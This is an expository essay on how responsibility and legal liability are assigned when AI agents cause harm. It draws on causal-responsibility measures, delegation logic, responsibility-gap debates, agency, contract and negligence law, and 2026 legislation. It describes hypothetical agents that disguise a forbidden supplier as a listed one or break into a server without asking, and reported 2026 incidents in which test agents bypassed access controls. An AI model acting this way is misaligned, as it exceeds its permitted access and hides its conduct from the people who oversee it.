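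Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, solve this by applying the test under changed circumstances. An act or omission is a cause if the outcome would depend on it after some other changes. If *k* is the smallest number of changes needed, the party's degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1), and a party that is not a cause has degree 0. In their example, a candidate wins an election 11–0. Five other voters would have to switch sides before any one vote became decisive, so each voter has degree 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, each of the six winning voters has degree 1.

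| Party | Changes needed before its conduct is decisive | Degree |
|---|---|---|
| Purchasing agent | None | 1 |
| Each monitor | One other monitor objects | 1/2 |
| Manager | None, if she would have cancelled the order on reading the alert | 1 |

These degrees add up to 1 + 3 × 1/2 + 1 = 3.5. They need not add up to 1, because each measures how far a single party was from being decisive, not that party's share of the loss. The agent and the manager could each have prevented the whole loss alone, so both have degree 1.

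To divide the 3,000 euros, a firm needs to know each party's share of responsibility. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) compares the parties within a single case using the Shapley value, a standard way to divide a joint result. Applying it here means imagining that the five parties correct their conduct one at a time, in random order. A party's share is the probability that its correction is the one that prevents the loss. A monitor's correction does so only if it comes second (probability 1/5) and another monitor's came first (probability 1/2), so each of the three monitors has a 10% share. The agent and the manager split the remaining 70%, at 35% each.

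The firm's own rules affect these degrees of responsibility. If one objection had been enough to block an order, each silent monitor would have had degree 1. That rule would also make the firm safer, because when all three monitors object to a bad order, any two could fail and the order would still be blocked. Each objection therefore has degree 1/3. Chockler and Halpern point out that low degrees like this indicate a system that tolerates faults. The disadvantage is that a false alarm from any one monitor would hold up a good order.

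Chockler writes in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016) that the measure qualitatively captures how people allocate responsibility. But she and Halpern conceded in the original paper that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name. The only voter in a 1–0 election and one of the winner's 100 voters in a 100–99 election both have degree 1, although the second voter may feel that the responsibility is more spread out. In the toner case, the bank that carried out the payment also has degree 1, although it did nothing wrong. To judge the parties, the finance director also has to ask what they knew and what they were supposed to do.

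### What each party knew

Chockler and Halpern define the degree of *blame* as the degree of responsibility a party should have expected, given its beliefs before it acted. In their example, one of the ten marksmen in a firing squad has a live bullet, and none of them knows which one. The marksman with the live bullet has degree of responsibility 1 for the prisoner's death, and the others have 0. If each thought he was as likely as the rest to have the live bullet, each has degree of blame 1/10.

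The manager's degree of blame depends on which act the director examines. Suppose she believed that one alert in 1,000 concerned a bad order that only she could stop. Her degree of blame for ignoring a single alert is then 0.001. But she has ignored 500 since the spring, and the probability that at least one concerned such an order is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 39%. Her degree of blame for deciding to stop reading the alerts is therefore about 0.39. The director should examine that decision, because the alert she missed on the day of the fraud was one of hundreds that looked the same.

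The director must also choose whether to judge the manager by what she believed or by what she should have believed. Chockler and Halpern describe a doctor whose patient dies from a drug's side effect. If the doctor had never heard of the side effect, his degree of blame is zero when judged by his own beliefs. A lawyer might argue that the medical literature documents it well, so he should have known and tested the patient. By that standard his blame is high. If the manager had an unopened report showing that the monitors missed one bad order in 20, the director could judge her by what she would have learned from it.

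Sometimes nobody can tell whether proper conduct would have helped. Suppose the firm loses money on 20 orders in 10,000 when managers read their alerts and on 30 when they don't. If reading alerts never causes a loss, there is a one-in-three chance that reading them would have prevented a loss that occurred when nobody did. The manager's degree of blame is then 1/3, or 1,000 of the 3,000 euros. Chockler and Halpern use the same reasoning for a farmer whose insecticide raises his neighbour's chance of catching a cold from 20% to 30%.

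### What the manager still answers for

The manager might reply that she handed the buying over to the agent, so the agent's orders are no longer her responsibility. Norman and Reed (2009), in *A Logic of Delegation*, reject this defence. They write T_y α when party *y* is responsible for the performance of action α, and S_x A when party *x* is responsible for a state of affairs A. If the manager *x* delegates an order α to the agent *y*, she is responsible for the agent's being responsible for it, or S_x T_y α. Two rules then apply:

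- S_x T_y α → T_y α: the agent is responsible for the order.
- S_x T_y α → T_x α: the manager is responsible for it too.

The second rule follows the old legal principle that whoever acts through another acts himself. Delegation therefore adds a responsible party but does not release the one who delegates. If the purchasing agent passes the order on to a toner agent, both agents are responsible, and so is whoever delegated to the purchasing agent.

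These rules cover the toner order that the manager asked for, but she never asked for one from an unlisted shop. Norman and Reed examine this kind of case through a psychiatric consultant who releases a patient from a confined ward. The patient goes home and murders his family. If F means "at some point in a possible future" and A is the murder, the consultant has made it possible for the patient to be responsible for A, or S_x F S_y A. One could draw either of two conclusions:

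- S_x F A: the consultant is responsible for the possibility of the murder.
- F S_x A: the consultant may become responsible for the murder itself.

Norman and Reed favour the weaker conclusion, under which the consultant might be charged with negligence but not murder. They doubt that many social systems could reasonably adopt the stronger one. On this view, the firm's manager answers for letting an agent that could use an unlisted shop do the buying, not for choosing the shop herself. The director should ask whether the manager could have foreseen such an order and what she did to prevent it, though the logic doesn't determine how much foresight is enough.

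A manager can also limit who else becomes involved. If she chose the agent because it buys well, she may want to stop it from passing the order on. Norman and Reed write this instruction as T_y α ∧ ∀z ¬S_y T_z α, which means the agent must be responsible for the order and must not be responsible for any other agent's being responsible for it. They use this form instead of forbidding an act called "delegating" because an agent can delegate through many kinds of message. If another department's agent buys the same toner on its own initiative, the purchasing agent has not disobeyed.

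### Duties that belong to a group

The monitors' duty is harder to assign because it belongs to all three. An instruction to object to orders from unlisted suppliers could mean any of the following in Norman and Reed's analysis:

| Instruction to the group | What each monitor answers for |
|---|---|
| Each of you must object | Its own objection |
| Each of you must make sure that all of you object | All three objections |
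| One of you must object | Nothing in particular |
| Each of you must make sure that at least two of you object | The existence of two objections |

On one reading of "one of you must object", the group has failed if nobody objects, but no member has broken a duty of its own. Norman and Reed find this reading of little use and prefer to make every member responsible for the group's result, even when only some members need to act.

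Their general definition includes a minimum number. If m₁, m₂ and m₃ are the three objections, each monitor in the last row of the table is responsible for

(m₁ ∧ m₂) ∨ (m₁ ∧ m₃) ∨ (m₂ ∧ m₃).

If the third monitor crashes, only the first combination remains, so the other two must both object. They can determine this only if they can detect the crash. The firm's monitors come from different vendors and can't detect one another's state, so it would be unfair to hold one vendor to a duty that depends on the others' programs. The firm would do better to require each monitor to object by itself. Under that requirement, if all three stay silent, each has fully broken its own duty, even though its causal degree is only 1/2.

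### Deciding in advance who owes an account

The firm could have settled many of these questions before the agent placed its first order. Amit Chopra and Munindar Singh, who study systems made up of people and software, propose that designers specify the party each norm binds and the party that may demand an account, or in Bovens's terms, the actor and the forum. "Orders must go to approved suppliers" is incomplete in their approach because it doesn't specify who owes this to whom.

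Matteo Baldoni and colleagues write such a relation as A(x, y, r, u), meaning that *x* must account to *y* for *u* whenever condition *r* holds. They want designers to check that *x* has control over *u*, either directly or through others who must account to *x*. For the firm, a specification might look like this:

| Who accounts (x) | To whom (y) | When (r) | For what (u) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's vendor | The manager | The agent orders from a new supplier | Whether the supplier was on the list |
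| Each monitor's vendor | The finance director | An order reaches the monitor | Whether the monitor checked it, and against which version of the list |
| The manager | The finance director | An alert arrives | Whether she accepted or cancelled the order |
| The finance director | The owner | The manager stops answering alerts | What he did about it |

This would have changed the outcome. A monitor would have had to record each check, so the director could have told a monitor that approved the order from one that never checked it. The manager would have had to answer every alert, and the director would have learned of the first missing answer in the spring, months before the fraud. He could then have set the payment system to hold any order that nobody had answered for.

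The check on control would have been useful even earlier. Without access to the supplier list, the manager couldn't have judged the orders, so the firm would have had to give her access or assign the duty to someone else. But a specification covers only the events its author thought of, and a manager can satisfy it by clicking "accepted" on every alert. The author may also assign the most awkward duties to whoever has the least power to refuse them.

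### The responsibility gap

Even with a perfect specification, a violation can occur for which nobody deserves blame. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, describes a European Commission report on autonomous vehicles that distinguished several things that may be missing after a machine causes harm: someone to explain the harm publicly, someone to blame, someone to pay for it, someone who had a duty to prevent it, or someone inclined to take responsibility for what the machine does. A firm can decide in advance who must explain harm and who must prevent it, and a legislature can decide who pays, but neither can make a person blameworthy by assigning blame to them.

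The argument for a gap is most convincing when no one has been careless. Suppose instead that the agent has learned from the firm's records that a listed supplier ships through a small web shop. It orders from the shop directly but enters the supplier's name. No one taught it to do this, and thorough testing had not revealed it. The monitors and an attentive manager see only the listed name. The shop goes bankrupt before it delivers. The agent has broken a rule by its own method rather than through a power cut or a typing error, but each person involved took reasonable care.

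In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) explains why there may be no one to blame for a violation. People are responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being free to choose among alternatives. With an ordinary machine, the manufacturer describes how it will behave, and the operator accepts responsibility by using it as described. If the machine doesn't behave as described, the manufacturer is responsible instead.

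A machine that keeps learning doesn't fit this arrangement. Matthias imagines a Mars vehicle that remembers which kinds of terrain were easy to cross and picks its route accordingly. It falls into a hole, though the operator gave no command that sent it there. The programmer implemented a suitable method correctly, and the vehicle based its decision on experience gathered after landing. Matthias adds that some systems learn by trial and error, so they have to make mistakes in order to learn, and a better engineer could not have prevented this. He concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or accept that nobody has enough control over some of the harms they cause to be responsible for them.

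In 2007, Robert Sparrow applied the argument to autonomous weapons. The more autonomous a weapon is, the more it can make choices its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged, and the commander who sends it out doesn't control those choices either. Punishing the weapon would be pointless. Sparrow held that a just war requires someone to be responsible for the deaths it causes, so he concluded that armies should not use such weapons.

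Today's purchasing agents only partly match Matthias's description. A language model's internal settings usually stay fixed while customers use it, so a vendor can rerun the same situation and study the result. The vendor still can't foresee every order, because new situations come up and nobody wrote the agent's behaviour out as rules.

### Taking a known risk

A vendor can measure how often its agent breaks a rule even if it can't predict which orders will be affected. If tests show one such order in 2,000, at an average cost of 3,000 euros, the firm chooses to accept an expected loss of 1.50 euros per order when it installs the agent. The large differences between models in the replays of the AISI exercise suggest that developers also influence the rate.

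In *The risks of autonomous machines*, Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023) argue that responsibility gaps don't exist. If designers, manufacturers or regulators allowed an unacceptable risk, they deserve indirect blame for the harm. If the risk was acceptable, nobody is to blame for the harm, so there is no gap. They therefore want the debate to focus on whether people build machines with a morally acceptable level of risk. According to Danaher, Daniel Tigard similarly holds that it is a mistake to demand that someone be blamed when neither the machine nor any human is a fitting target.

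Whether this removes the gap depends on what people expect after a harm. Most people accept that a careful driver is not to blame for hitting a child who ran into the road. They may find it harder to accept that no one is to blame when a machine selected its victim, because the harm then resembles a decision. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp's view is more convincing for a toner order, where the firm mainly wants its money back and fewer such orders. Sparrow's view is harder to dismiss for weapons, where the relatives of someone killed can reasonably demand that a person answer for the choice.

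### How much harm a gap does

Peter Königs took a middle position in 2022, arguing that responsibility gaps may exist but need not worry anyone much. *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"* (Champagne, 2025) quotes his main claims to dispute them. Königs limits gaps to harms that didn't result from carelessness or malice. He thinks the most compelling worry is that people will take less care if nobody is responsible, but a negligent manufacturer, programmer or operator remains blameworthy. On this view, a manager who ignores 500 alerts can't excuse herself by pointing to the agent's autonomy.

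Champagne replies that a responsibility gap is undesirable by definition, just as a calamity is, so it would be incoherent to accept that one exists and not mind it. This shows at most that a gap is undesirable, not how undesirable it is or whether the machine's benefits outweigh it.

Champagne's other objection is that an autonomous machine's decisions have no causal link to its maker, so even a morally perfect company could not foresee or limit them. But he uses "autonomous" in a sense close to having free will, and he writes that nobody has yet built robots that can make their own decisions. A purchasing agent whose rate of violations changes with its training is not autonomous in that sense. Champagne also suggests that companies should publicly accept the consequences before they release a machine, which is close to the liability firebreaks of Tomašev and colleagues. A firm can do this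 without settling whether responsibility gaps exist.

Königs's answer assumes that somebody can find out who was careless. If the monitors kept no records, the director couldn't tell a vendor with a faulty product from one whose program never received the order. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) calls the current concept of a gap defective and proposes replacing it with two narrower ones, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments". In the firm, missing records would be a problem of knowledge, and a manager who must answer for orders she can't cancel would have a problem of control. Better records address the first problem, but the second requires giving her more power or less responsibility. Mateescu's 2026 demand that users be able to identify what an agent did, and under whose authority, addresses the problem of knowledge.

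### When a gap may be welcome

Danaher argues that people should sometimes leave a responsibility gap open. He has in mind *tragic choices*, in which moral obligations conflict and any decision leaves one unmet, as when a doctor can save only one of two patients. People who make such choices may suffer for it, and others may blame them whatever they decide. Handing the choice to other people only moves the burden. A machine could weigh the competing claims without distress, but Danaher thinks this relieves people of the burden only if they don't then insist on tracing responsibility back to a human.

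The main objection comes from Ezio Di Nucci's work. Danaher discusses it using the example of hospital managers who could either decide how to divide money among treatments or let a machine decide. If the managers would have been responsible for their own decision, it is hard to see why choosing the machine should relieve them of any responsibility. Danaher answers that a decision to delegate can be blameless even if the resulting choice is not, as when two farmers in a dispute over land ask an arbitrator to divide it. He also doubts that anyone should be blamed for the outcome of a tragic choice.

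The last point is persuasive, but it excuses the managers because the choice was tragic, and it would excuse them equally if they had decided without a machine. They would still answer for installing a system they had not tested. Danaher accepts a similar limit, since he would delegate only to a system that people have reason to consider reliable. His argument also does not help the purchasing manager. The toner order was not a tragic choice, because the firm could have bought from a listed supplier without wronging anyone.

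### Blaming the nearest human

When people are eager to fill a gap in responsibility, they may blame the wrong person. Madeleine Elish calls this the *moral crumple zone*. A human near an automated system can absorb the blame and so protect the system and its owners, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers. Danaher describes Elish's concern that, in automated driving, blame may fall on users who had no say in how the system works.

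The manager is in a similar position. Whether she deserves the blame depends on her workload. Her unread alert is the easiest failure to find in the records, and her causal degree of 1 seems to confirm her guilt, but neither shows how many alerts she had to read. At two minutes each, five alerts a day would have taken her ten minutes, and she would have little excuse for stopping. But 300 a day would have taken ten hours, and whoever gave her that task could have known she would fail and should answer for the loss before she does.

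The director can test for a crumple zone by asking whether a competent replacement for the manager, with the same time, information and powers, would probably have stopped the order. If not, dismissing her would leave the firm as exposed as before. He should also ask who knew she had stopped reading, because a superior who knew and did nothing had more power to fix the problem than she did.

### Sharing responsibility with software

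Some philosophers would assign some responsibility to the software. Danaher reports that Tigard thinks some kinds of responsibility may suit some machines, and that Christian List compares certain AI systems to companies and other groups, which people already treat as responsible. Sven Nyholm leaves responsibility with people and treats the human as a supervisor, who can be responsible for a machine's acts without controlling each one. Norman and Reed's logic allows a software agent to be responsible for an action, but they mean something narrower than blame.

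Saying that "the agent was responsible for checking the list" is practical because it helps an investigator decide where to look first and can help the vendor decide what to repair. Whether the law should treat the agent as a person is a separate question.

The objection to holding software responsible is that organisations will use its responsibility to reduce their own. Alan Rubel and colleagues call this *agency laundering*, in which an organisation obscures its part in a result by handing the decision to a machine. Their example, as Danaher recounts it, is Facebook, whose automated advertising system made anti-semitic advertisements possible. The company promised to change its practices but denied responsibility for what had happened.

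The danger depends on how the firm counts responsibility. In Norman and Reed's logic, the agent's responsibility does not reduce the manager's, and with Chockler and Halpern's degrees, adding the agent at degree 1 leaves hers at 1. But if shares must add up to 100%, any share given to a program leaves less for people. In the toner case, the agent and the three monitors together have 65% of the responsibility, or 1,950 of the 3,000 euros. Software can't pay that, so if the firm leaves this share with the programs, nobody bears most of the loss. The firm should therefore name a person or company to answer for each program before the program starts work.

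## Who is liable in law

A firm can decide which of its people answer for its software, but that decision doesn't bind outsiders. If the purchasing agent exceeds its 5,000-euro limit by ordering 7,000 euros' worth of toner from an honest supplier, the supplier will want to be paid. If the agent leaks a customer's data, the customer will want compensation. Courts settle such claims mostly with rules that predate AI agents, and many of those rules concern people who act for others.

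### How agency law treats a human agent

The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American common law, defines agency as a relationship in which two parties agree that one will act on the other's behalf and under the other's control. Suppose the firm employs a human buyer with the same 5,000-euro limit.

Her *actual authority* covers what she can reasonably believe the firm wants her to do, based on what the firm has told or shown her. An order of 7,000 euros is outside it. Her *apparent authority* covers what a supplier can reasonably believe she may do, based on what the firm has told or shown the supplier. If the firm has paid for several of her larger orders without complaint, a supplier that doesn't know about her limit can rely on the next one, and the firm has to pay.

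The buyer owes the firm obedience, so she must follow its lawful instructions and stay within her actual authority. She also owes it loyalty. She may not take a secret commission from a supplier, help the supplier against the firm in the same deal, compete with the firm, or use its confidential information for her own purposes. She must also tell the firm facts she knows it would want.

If a firm's employee harms somebody, the firm is liable if it authorised the act, approved it afterwards, or was careless in choosing, training or supervising her. Even if it was careful, it generally has to pay for wrongs she commits in the course of her work. The injured person can also sue her, and the firm can recover losses caused by her disobedience. If a supplier can't hold the firm to an order she placed, it can claim from her for pretending to have authority.

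### Which parts fail for software

According to the *Restatement*, a computer program cannot be a principal or an agent, because programs are "at present" instruments of the people who use them. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, notes that "at present" allows for a different rule later, and that legal scholars disagree. Matthew Scherer argues that agency law already expects agents to have intelligence and discretion and sometimes to act against their instructions. Anthony Bellia argues that nobody would recognise a user and a bot as principal and agent. Kolt uses agency law to find problems that AI agents cause, but leaves open whether courts should apply it directly to those agents.

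Rules that depend on the agent's own liability fail, because software has no legal personality and owns nothing. Neither the firm nor the supplier can recover its loss from the purchasing agent. The duty of loyalty is also much weaker, since it relies largely on the threat that disloyal agents will have to pay. Matthew Oliver, whom Kolt quotes, points out that a developer could program an agent to care about its own resources, but that this would create the conflicts of interest that agency law tries to prevent. The duty to disclose is hard to apply because it covers what an agent knows or should know, and researchers can't yet reliably determine what a language model knows.

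Apparent authority applies more easily to software agents because it depends on what the firm did and what the supplier reasonably believed, and neither requires the software to have a mind. If the agent's credential states a limit of 5,000 euros and the supplier has checked it, the supplier can't reasonably believe that the agent has authority to place an order for 7,000.

Applying agency law to software could even leave outsiders who are harmed worse off. Under that law, a principal's liability for an agent's wrongs depends partly on how much control the principal has. Oliver warns that operators could then avoid liability by failing to control their programs. Treating the software as an instrument prevents this, because a firm can't claim that its tool acted independently.

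Kolt's framework has critics. In a review of his article for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, Eliza Mik asks when a tool becomes an actor, and whether "conflicts of interest" in software are anything more than bad programming or sloppy prompts. Desai and Riedl (2025), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, treat agency law as a list of harms to avoid and look to software engineering for the remedies, such as interfaces that refuse unauthorised orders. They would also have developers train agents to be loyal, and have agents explain their plans before acting. These measures help prevent losses but don't settle who pays when the controls fail.

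Lee (2025) argues in *AI Agents' Shadow Principals* that agency law overlooks an important party, the developer. Developers have a persistent, largely hidden influence over an agent that supposedly acts for its user, so she calls them *shadow principals*. For example, a developer could set up a firm's purchasing agent to favour shops that share revenue with the developer. A human buyer who did this would be taking a secret commission, but here the commission goes to the developer, which agency law doesn't clearly treat as either principal or agent. Lee would adapt the duty of loyalty to cover such developers.

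Agency law can already apply to some software companies, if not to their programs. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California let a job applicant pursue the claim that a vendor of AI hiring software was liable for discrimination as the employer's agent. The alleged agent was the vendor, a company that can pay damages, rather than its software.

Most of this debate concerns common-law countries. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), a review of the literature, notes that it largely leaves out civil law and other legal traditions, so a firm in France or Germany can't assume that the American answers apply.

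### Contracts that software makes

A contract requires agreement, so it may be unclear whether the firm is bound by an order that nobody there knew about. According to *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), a guide for businesses by the law firm Dickinson Wright, an "electronic agent" can bind its user to a contract even if no human reviewed the deal. This rule comes from the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model statute that nearly every US state has adopted. If American law applied, the firm would probably have to pay for the 7,000-euro toner order. UETA lets a person undo an order if they mistyped the quantity on a website that gave them no chance to correct it, but this doesn't help a firm whose own software ordered too much.

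UNCITRAL, the United Nations commission on trade law, adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024. Unless the parties agree otherwise, it attributes an automated system's action to whoever uses the system for that purpose. However, the other party can't rely on an action if it knew, or should have known, that the user could not reasonably have expected that action. A 7,000-euro toner order would stand because it looks ordinary to the supplier, but an order of 70,000 cartridges for an office of thirty people probably would not. The model law applies only where a legislature enacts it.

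In *Quoine v B2C2*, Singapore's courts dealt with a faulty trading program that sold cryptocurrency for about 250 times its going price. To settle the dispute, the judges asked what the program's author had meant it to do, as the chief technology officer of GovTech Singapore, a government agency, explains in The Business Times' *Who is accountable when an AI agent decides?*. That worked because the program always did exactly what its instructions said. But nobody wrote an instruction that makes a language model choose a particular toner, so a court may find no programmer's intention to examine. What the manager told the agent and what the supplier could see would be better evidence.

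### Wrong information

An agent can cause a loss just by saying something false. In 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about discounts for bereaved travellers. It wrongly told him he could book at full price and claim the discount within 90 days. When Air Canada refused to pay, he took the airline to a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity" responsible for its own words.

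In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued, in effect, that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A British Columbia tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and ordered the airline to pay damages. It treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website and held that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot's information accurate. The decision doesn't bind other courts, but the law firm Dickinson Wright expects American judges to reach the same result.

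New York City's MyCity chatbot gave advice that was at least as bad, telling business owners that they could legally take a cut of their workers' tips. Yet the city never had to defend the chatbot in court, according to Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*. Liability for a misstatement depends on somebody having relied on it, lost money and decided that a claim was worth the trouble.

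### Carelessness and foreseeable harm

A claim in negligence generally requires a duty of care, a failure to take reasonable precautions, a legally recognised injury, and a causal link between the failure and the injury. The Business Times article tests these requirements on a personal-assistant agent that has to sign its user up for a class at midnight. The server with her data is down for maintenance, so the agent breaks into it and leaks other people's personal information. Its reasoning shows that it would normally have asked her first, but it decided she was asleep and the class might fill up.

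A duty of care is hard to establish because the company that built the model has never heard of the company whose server the agent attacked. Foreseeability can also be hard to show. A defendant only has to have foreseen the general kind of harm, so a bank with a trading agent can foresee trading losses without predicting the exact glitch. But few people who ask an assistant to book a class would foresee a cyberattack. Kolt doubts that a foreseeability requirement suits agents whose behaviour is so hard to predict. The requirement becomes easier to meet as reports of incidents accumulate, because a developer that has read about agents breaking into servers can hardly claim that another break-in was unforeseeable.

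Causation may be the hardest part to prove. The user's instruction, a missing safeguard or the model's training could each have caused the break-in, and the evidence is in logs and code that a victim can't see. Maarten Herbosch thinks existing law, with some refinement, can cope. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* reports that he compares the problem to medical malpractice, where courts already deal with uncertain causes.

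American judges sometimes decide whether a precaution was reasonable by comparing its cost with the harm it would prevent. Suppose a filter that keeps customers' data out of the purchasing agent's messages costs 2,000 euros a year and lowers the yearly chance of a 100,000-euro leak from 5% to 1%. It prevents an expected 4% × 100,000 = 4,000 euros of harm a year, so a firm that does without it is negligent under this test. If the filter cost 6,000 euros a year, the firm could leave it out without being liable in negligence for a leak, and the customers would bear the loss.

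### Defective products

Product liability can make a manufacturer pay even if it was careful. The EU's new Product Liability Directive explicitly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, while the 1985 rules still apply to older ones. The claimant must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. It can also presume the defect or the causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that the claim is likely to be true. A manufacturer is also liable for a defect introduced later by an update under its control.

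The directive allows people, but not companies, to claim for injury, damage to private property and the loss of private data. Someone whose home assistant deletes her family photographs might be able to claim the cost of restoring them. The purchasing firm could not use the directive to recover 3,000 euros that its agent sent to a fraudulent shop, and would have to rely on its contract with the vendor or on national law. The European Commission also proposed rules to make negligence claims over AI easier to prove, but withdrew them in 2025.

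United States law is less settled on whether an AI system is a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal court in Florida let product liability claims against a chatbot company proceed, but it did not decide whether the chatbot was defective.

### The defence that the AI acted alone

California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the system caused the harm by itself. Other defences remain available, and the victim still has to prove that the defendant is liable. In the case of the class booking, the developer could not argue that the agent chose to break in on its own, but it could still argue that nobody could have foreseen the break-in or that somebody else was at fault.

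Liability is easier to contest under laws against hacking because they usually require intent. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation, and lets victims sue if they lost at least 5,000 dollars. A company that didn't know what its agent was doing may lack the necessary intent.

It is also uncertain whose permission an agent needs. A preliminary injunction in *Amazon v. Perplexity*, discussed in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026), suggests that an agent needs permission from both its user and the platform. If other courts agree, the firm's signed mandate won't be enough to let its agent buy from a shop that bans automated customers. Pattison and colleagues would prefer a rule based on the user's rights, under which anyone entitled to use a service could normally do so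 through an authorised agent, and platforms could restrict agents only to prevent concrete harm.

### What governments proposed in 2026

On 1 October 2026, US senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which addresses the missing intent. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, the bill would apply parts of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to operators who knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes damage by hacking. Developers would face civil and criminal liability if they failed to put reasonable safeguards in place when they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack. Federal and state attorneys general could sue to stop violations.

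The bill had not passed when Dickinson Wright described it on 9 November, and President Trump has repeatedly rejected further regulation of AI. Keith (2026) reports in *Panel* that participants at a Congressional panel in October warned against assuming that a developer had criminal intent just because its agent broke the law. The bill's test of what a developer knew partly addresses this concern. But nearly every capable coding agent can now do some hacking, so much would depend on what judges accept as a reasonable safeguard.

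Senator Mark Warner's similarly named AI AGENT Act, released as a discussion draft in June, deals with loyalty instead. An agent acting for a consumer on a large online platform would owe the consumer duties like those of a human agent, and the consumer could limit or revoke its authority. Goodman (2026), in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, explains that if a customer chose Amazon's assistant, Alexa, Amazon would have to ensure that it served the customer's interests. This would give a legal basis to part of what Lee wants. Goodman adds that agents can't yet identify a consumer's interests reliably enough for the scheme to work, and that consumers can't yet follow what agents do. According to Grande (2026), in *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*, a House Democrat published another draft on 7 October that would make it easier to sue AI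 developers for damages.

Singapore has so far avoided new liability rules. In January 2026, its Infocomm Media Development Authority published a voluntary framework for agentic AI, which advises organisations to limit an agent's risks in advance and keep humans accountable for it. In May, a working group of lawyers and technologists published a discussion paper on liability. A Business Times article drawing on that paper concludes that a company should be able to show that it acted as a sensible business would have.

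### What providers write into their contracts

Legislators are considering making AI companies liable. Dickinson Wright reports, however, that at least one large provider has updated its commercial terms to make business customers "solely responsible" if the AI makes a mistake.

Such a clause binds only the provider and its customer. Someone whose data the agent leaked never signed it, so they can still sue either company. But the clause affects which company ends up paying. Suppose the purchasing agent leaks a supplier's data, a court orders the firm to pay 40,000 euros, and the firm can show that a fault in the model caused the leak. Without the clause, the firm might recover most of this from the provider. If the clause is valid, the firm bears the whole loss, even though only the provider could have fixed the model.

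Some version of this clause is defensible, because the provider doesn't know whether a customer will use its model to buy toner or to manage a hospital's drug stocks, and it can't supervise either. The customer chooses the task, the credentials and the spending limit, so it is reasonable to hold the customer responsible for those choices. But the word "solely" also makes the customer responsible for the provider's mistakes. A firm with enough bargaining power should ask for an exception for faults in the model, and for access to the logs it would need to prove one. A small firm will probably have to accept the standard terms, so a legislature that wants providers to pay for such faults would have to limit what these clauses can exclude.

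### Two tests: Hugging Face and Medicare

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform where developers store and share AI models and code. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* and press reports give the following sequence:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion. |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its own agents were probably responsible and moves to contain them. |
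| 18 August | OpenAI announces that it has paused part of its training for two weeks. |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its report. METR and Redwood Research, two research organisations, publish their own. |
| September | Senator Hawley opens an investigation of OpenAI. |
| 30 September | A Senate subcommittee holds a hearing on the incident. |

METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. OpenAI has done much of what Bovens's definition of accountability requires of an actor. It identified itself as the source, published an explanation and let outsiders examine the evidence. Its explanation also reached a forum with the power to ask questions. But *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that the hearing ended without agreement on what to do next.

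OpenAI imposed the clearest consequences on itself. Besides the August pause, it announced a wider one in September after further incidents. It also shelved the release of a new model. The Federal Trade Commission is investigating OpenAI and other AI companies, but Axios reported that this inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face incident.

Dickinson Wright describes two lawsuits that could lead courts to impose measures OpenAI did not choose. The company whose systems the agents entered is not a plaintiff in either. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, a nonprofit, sued OpenAI under California's laws on computer access and unfair competition. OpenAI is contesting the claim and points to its report, its slower development and the model it held back. Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, and wants a court to stop the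 company from developing new models unless a third party has approved its safeguards.

The other test is the June access to an Australian portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Dickinson Wright includes an Australian government website with health information in its list of recent incidents, most of which it connects to OpenAI. It also reports that OpenAI has notified "dozens of third parties" and has listed the kinds of actions its agents took, such as bypassing access controls.

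An organisation that receives a notice can search its own logs, but a general list of misconduct doesn't tell a patient whether an agent opened her file. Under Australia's data-breach rules, the organisation that holds the records must inform the people affected and the privacy regulator if serious harm is likely. That organisation may not know who ran the agent unless the developer tells it. To claim compensation from the developer, the patient would also have to show what the agent did with her records and what harm followed. The California and Florida lawsuits are unlikely to help her with any of this. Unlike her, Hugging Face had engineers who could investigate, and it soon knew which company to deal with.

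### Who should pay

Kolt suggests allocating liability according to each party's ability to prevent the harm and its resources to repair it. By this standard, the *developer* should pay for faults in the model, because it has the test results and can correct the fault for every customer at once. The *deployer* (the purchasing firm in the toner example) should pay for giving the agent too much access or failing to supervise it. A private *user* can do little about either problem, so she should be liable for deliberately telling an agent to do wrong, but not for failing to inspect software she has no way to inspect.

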